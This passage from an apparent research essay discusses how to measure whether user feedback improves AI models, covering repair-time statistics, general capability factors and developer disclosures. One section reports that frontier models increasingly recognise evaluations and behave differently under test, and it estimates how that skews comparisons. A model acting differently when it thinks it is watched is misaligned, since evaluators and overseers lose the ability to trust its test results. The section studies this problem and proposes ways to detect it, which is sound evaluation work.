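Measures of repair time should also account for failures that nobody has repaired yet. If a developer repairs five of ten reported failures after 30 days and the other five are still unrepaired after 300, the average for the repaired failures alone is 30 days, which makes the developer look faster than it is. It is better to publish the share of failures still unrepaired after 30, 90 and 180 days.

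Outsiders could do some of this now with dated complaints from public forums, if they can still test old versions of the models. But only the developer knows which problems its staff had already found.

### What a general score can and cannot add

Researchers might hope to skip these experiments by measuring general ability directly. Haznitrama and colleagues found a general factor across benchmarks that accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in models' scores. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models identically.

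A strong general factor doesn't mean that models have one underlying ability, as a small example shows.

| Model | Law score | Programming score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, first developer | 20 | 30 |
| 2023, second developer | 30 | 20 |
| 2026, first developer | 80 | 90 |
| 2026, second developer | 90 | 80 |

In each year, the model that is better at law is worse at programming. Yet the correlation between the two abilities across all four models is about 0.95, because the later models are better at both. Either extra compute or separate feedback from lawyers and programmers could have produced this pattern.

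*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) raises this problem and adds that models' scores can also rise together because they learn from much of the same text. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about comparing models released years apart. Krakauer found that a single factor explained 92 per cent of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among models released after reasoning models arrived. That might mean models have become more specialised, but he had complete scores for only four models in the later group and treats the result as provisional.

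Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found signs of a smaller second factor, which separates models good at working as agents from those good at vision and maths. This factor was only borderline significant. Developers might differ in this way because of their customers, their research priorities or the tasks they buy.

A general score is more useful for spotting exceptions. Suppose models with a certain score usually complete 60 per cent of a set of pharmacy tasks, but one model with that score completes 72 per cent, and its developer has many pharmacists among its customers. Greater general ability probably can't explain the extra 12 points, but feedback could. The developer might also have hired pharmacists to write practice tasks, so the result would be a reason to run one of the experiments but couldn't replace them.

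We also can't tell from the score how much of a model's progress is missing. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure has units that always represent the same amount of ability. A rise from 20 to 35 per cent on one test may be a bigger gain in ability than a rise from 50 to 80 per cent on another. This is another reason to compare groups of tasks that start from the same success rate.

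### When models recognise a test

All of these experiments assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in deployment. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that frontier models increasingly recognise evaluations and change their behaviour accordingly. They mainly worry that tests will underestimate bad behaviour, but this change could also distort a comparison of skill. A model that thinks it is being tested might check its work more carefully than it would for a customer.

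This matters most if the model recognises one group of tasks more easily than the other. For example, the reported failures might come from untidy customer sessions and the private ones from neatly labelled files. Suppose the new model recognises the neat files and works more carefully on them, raising its success rate on the private failures from 35 to 45 per cent. The share of the gain specific to reporting would then appear to be 50 per cent, or (50 − 25) / 50, instead of 70 per cent.

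If the model takes the same extra care in both groups, the difference between them won't change much. The researchers should therefore put every task in the same format and mix the two groups together. They could also give the agent the tasks during an ordinary working day. Comparing results with and without obvious signs of a test would show how much those signs change the results. Newer models may be better at noticing them, so the researchers would have to repeat the comparison for each generation.

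### What developers would have to disclose

Outsiders can give a model lessons and keep failures private, but they can't vary a frontier model's training data. They also need figures from the developer to tell whether an improvement followed from a complaint or from a larger training run.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures for tracking how much of AI research has been automated and what effects this has. They include staff surveys, how researchers spend their time and how compute is divided among activities. Several would help with the dispute over feedback, but none covers data from users.

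| Figure to disclose | What it would help to show | Closest measure in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training data and practice tasks that came from customers, and share from staff use | How much feedback reaches a new model | None |
| Compute used for training, experiments, staff and customers | Whether a model improved because of extra compute | Distribution of compute usage |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score, with and without users' data | How much compute the feedback is worth | Compute efficiency, with all causes combined |
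| Dates of first report, training cutoff, repair and release | Whether reports lead to repairs | Reviews of defects in AI-written research work |

The measure of compute efficiency that Chan and colleagues propose combines the effects of several causes, as the estimates of algorithmic progress do. Reporting it for models trained with and without users' data would separate out at least one of those effects. Chan and colleagues also propose defect reviews that record how serious each defect was and when it was found. Developers could keep the same record for customers' complaints and add whether each complaint led to a test, a practice task, a change to the harness or nothing.

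Some of these figures would be awkward for companies to publish. Chan and colleagues rate the division of compute as highly sensitive, since it would show competitors how many chips a company has and how productively it uses them. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect the companies but wouldn't help much here, because the most informative comparison is between developers with many users and those with few. An evaluator who saw each company's figures in private could publish just the result of that comparison. METR's access to Anthropic shows that a company will sometimes agree to this kind of arrangement.

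Someone would also have to check the figures. A company has a reason to exaggerate how much it learns from customers when it wants them to share their data, and to understate it when it faces questions about privacy. Chan and colleagues recommend that independent organisations corroborate what companies report. To check repair times, an auditor could submit a few dozen complaints through an ordinary customer's account, then test each new model to see when the faults disappear.
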